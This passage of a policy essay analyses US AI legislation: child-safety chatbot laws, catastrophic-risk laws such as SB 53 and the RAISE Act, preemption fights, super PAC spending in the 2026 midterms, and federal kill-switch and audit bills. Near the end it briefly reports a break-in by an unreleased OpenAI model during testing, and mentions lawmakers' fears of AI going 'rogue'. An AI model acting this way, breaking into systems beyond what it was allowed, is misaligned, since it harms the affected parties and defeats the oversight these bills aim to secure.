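Child-safety groups backed a stronger bill, AB 1064. It would have let companies offer companion chatbots to children only if they showed that the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming them (CalMatters, 2025). Companies would probably have had to test the bots to show this. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors. Two industry groups had come to support SB 243 as the milder alternative (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*).

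So far this fits the paper's warning better than its hope. But parents' worries were broad enough to lead campaigners to ask for audits and something close to mandatory testing. The campaigners lost both late in the process, after heavy lobbying.

### Laws written for catastrophe

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises their duties, which the table compares with those of SB 243:

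| Law | Main duties | Does it reach the other kind of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Disclosure, a suicide-prevention procedure, yearly reports | No, it covers only companion chatbots |
| SB 53, California | Published plans for managing catastrophic risk, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Hardly, because the harm must be on a very large scale |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety disclosures, incident reports, a new oversight office | Hardly, for the same reason |
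| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly independent audits of safety commitments, from 2028 | Not directly, though auditors could take on other work later |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harmed many children in separate incidents would not meet this definition.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the vetoed SB 1047, also wrote SB 53. Its sponsors included the youth organisation Encode, and Anthropic endorsed it. They talked about transparency and dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and said much less about extinction. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's bill, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the law.

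Outrage over chatbots probably did not produce the California and New York laws, given the timing. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, two months before Garcia's lawsuit made her son's death widely known. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before the press covered Raine's death. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243. Public anger about chatbots may have made the governors more willing to sign, but the campaigns for these laws had begun separately.

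Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians won't act against entrenched interests unless the public ranks AI high among its problems. These laws passed when the public still ranked it low, but the companies could accept them. In September 2025, legislators removed requirements for independent audits from both SB 53 and SB 243. That suggests the industry resists audits whichever danger they are meant to prevent, and that stricter laws may still need public pressure.

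Illinois did get its audits in July 2026, after a year of news about chatbots, data centres and job losses, as the spillover argument would predict. But by then OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted states to agree on similar rules. OpenAI's head of global affairs called this "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts.

Finding that states with child-safety laws also pass laws on catastrophic risk would be weak evidence that the first led to the second, because some states pass more AI laws of every kind. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 state AI bills. States introduced more of them if they leaned Democratic and had younger populations, or if they had high incomes and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois fit both descriptions, which may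 be enough to explain why they acted on catastrophic risk.

The worry about symbolic measures applies beyond child safety. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) identified 3,124 state AI bills and found that one in four would only set up a task force, study or report. A task force can lead to a stronger law later, but it can also let legislators say they have acted.

### The 99 to 1 vote

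The best evidence for spillover is the Senate's vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a provision from President Trump's budget bill. The provision, backed by some Republicans, would have blocked states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that a second attempt to block state laws, attached to a defence bill, also failed.

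Child safety was prominent in the fight. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn then decided the exemptions were too weak. She said the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and led the effort to remove it.

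Other opponents had different reasons. Seventeen Republican governors defended states' right to make their own laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican in the House, objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, which is closer to a worry about catastrophe. Few of the public arguments were about extinction.

We can't tell which argument decided the vote, because a roll call doesn't record senators' reasons. The margin also overstates how many of them disliked the idea, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once the compromise had collapsed. But Blackburn's change of mind clearly mattered, and she explained it largely in terms of present harms.

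People who were worried about children and musicians helped to win the vote, and so helped to preserve states' freedom to regulate catastrophic risks, whether or not they intended to. Under the Senate's version, states that enforced AI laws would have risked losing federal money. California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, less than three months after the vote.

This kind of alliance is fragile, though. A compromise that protected every child-safety law but still blocked laws like SB 53 might have satisfied Blackburn. Campaigners who care about catastrophic risk would then have lost their most useful allies.

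### Whether Congress follows public discussion

The spillover argument also assumes that politicians pay attention to what the public says about AI. Schiff (2024) tested this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, using about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 by members of Congress. Schiff sorted the tweets by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries.

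The table shows how much more members of Congress tweeted about each subject in weeks when public tweets about it rose by one standard deviation:

| Subject of the tweets | Increase in tweets by Congress | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | Yes |
| Innovation and the economy | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13% | No |
| International competition | 4% | No |

The increase for AI in general was about 1.5 tweets a week, on top of the usual 6.7. A second analysis, which allowed for news coverage and for influence in both directions, gave similar results.

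This is weaker evidence for campaigns about jobs than it first appears, because Schiff's economic category was mostly about growth, productivity and training. A tweet celebrating an AI start-up fits it better than one from a worker who fears redundancy. The ethics category included safety as well as bias and inequality, so the study can't separate present harms from catastrophic ones.

The result for ethics is also inconclusive. Thirteen percent isn't far below 20%, and with so few tweets from Congress, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Schiff cautions against treating any of the results as proof of causation, since an outside event could prompt both the public and politicians to tweet about AI in the same week. All the data come from before ChatGPT, and politicians' tweets are weak evidence of how they will vote.

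### Money against safety laws

Industry-funded committees tried to make supporting AI regulation politically risky in the 2026 elections. The largest, Leading the Future, backed candidates in both parties who opposed a "patchwork" of state AI rules, according to *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (Fox News, 2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group's leaders urged lawmakers in January not to be distracted by "demagoguery". Candidates can use the patchwork argument to oppose a particular safety law without claiming that AI is safe.

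The group's first major target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that an affiliate spent over $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million on the other side. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

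A politician might conclude that writing a law on catastrophic risk is dangerous. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel, who helped to write a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, a present harm. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the overall results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
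|---|---|---|
| Position | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Some of the winners it backed don't share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation.

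The attack on Bores also hurt the group. It mobilised advocates of AI safety, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after employees protested. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. One exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

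None of these races can show that a candidate's position on AI decided the result. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and voters were also considering the economy, health care and a war. Bores's defeat is just as hard to interpret, because the side that supported the RAISE Act spent nearly twice as much as the other side.

Several winners combined present harms and catastrophe in the way Trippenbach and colleagues expect, though so far only in speeches and promises. In a victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards for AI.

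### The bills in Congress

The federal bills that come closest to addressing catastrophic risks followed a real incident. House members introduced two of them on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that refused would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Lieu warned that AI systems could "go rogue" and cause catastrophic harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* lists ControlAI among the groups that support the bill.

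The bill might not cover the incident its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and incident reports. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

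The incident can't have inspired the audits, because the draft that the sponsors published on 4 June already required one every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed government testing of powerful models, Reuters reports. The incident seems to have made existing ideas more urgent. Later proposals include the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would develop ways to find and control AI agents, and Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence.

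None of these bills has become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their next caucus chair, wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan began rewriting the bill instead and may go ahead without him.

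The original FRONTIER Act and Trahan's version treat state laws differently. The original would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports for AI developers, but states could still regulate harms to children, workers and victims of discrimination. A parent who had campaigned for SB 243 would keep that law, but California could lose much of SB 53. In exchange, the whole country would get audits that SB 53 doesn't require. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

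Democrats will control both chambers in January, but they will still need Republican votes. Their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

Protecting children is one of the few goals that Democrats and the White House share, since the White House included it in the legislative framework it published in March. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with that framework. Democrats could try to add a requirement to audit the most powerful models to a popular bill on chatbots and children, which is the kind of spillover Trippenbach and colleagues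 want. But Republicans could use the same bill to override state laws on catastrophic risk.
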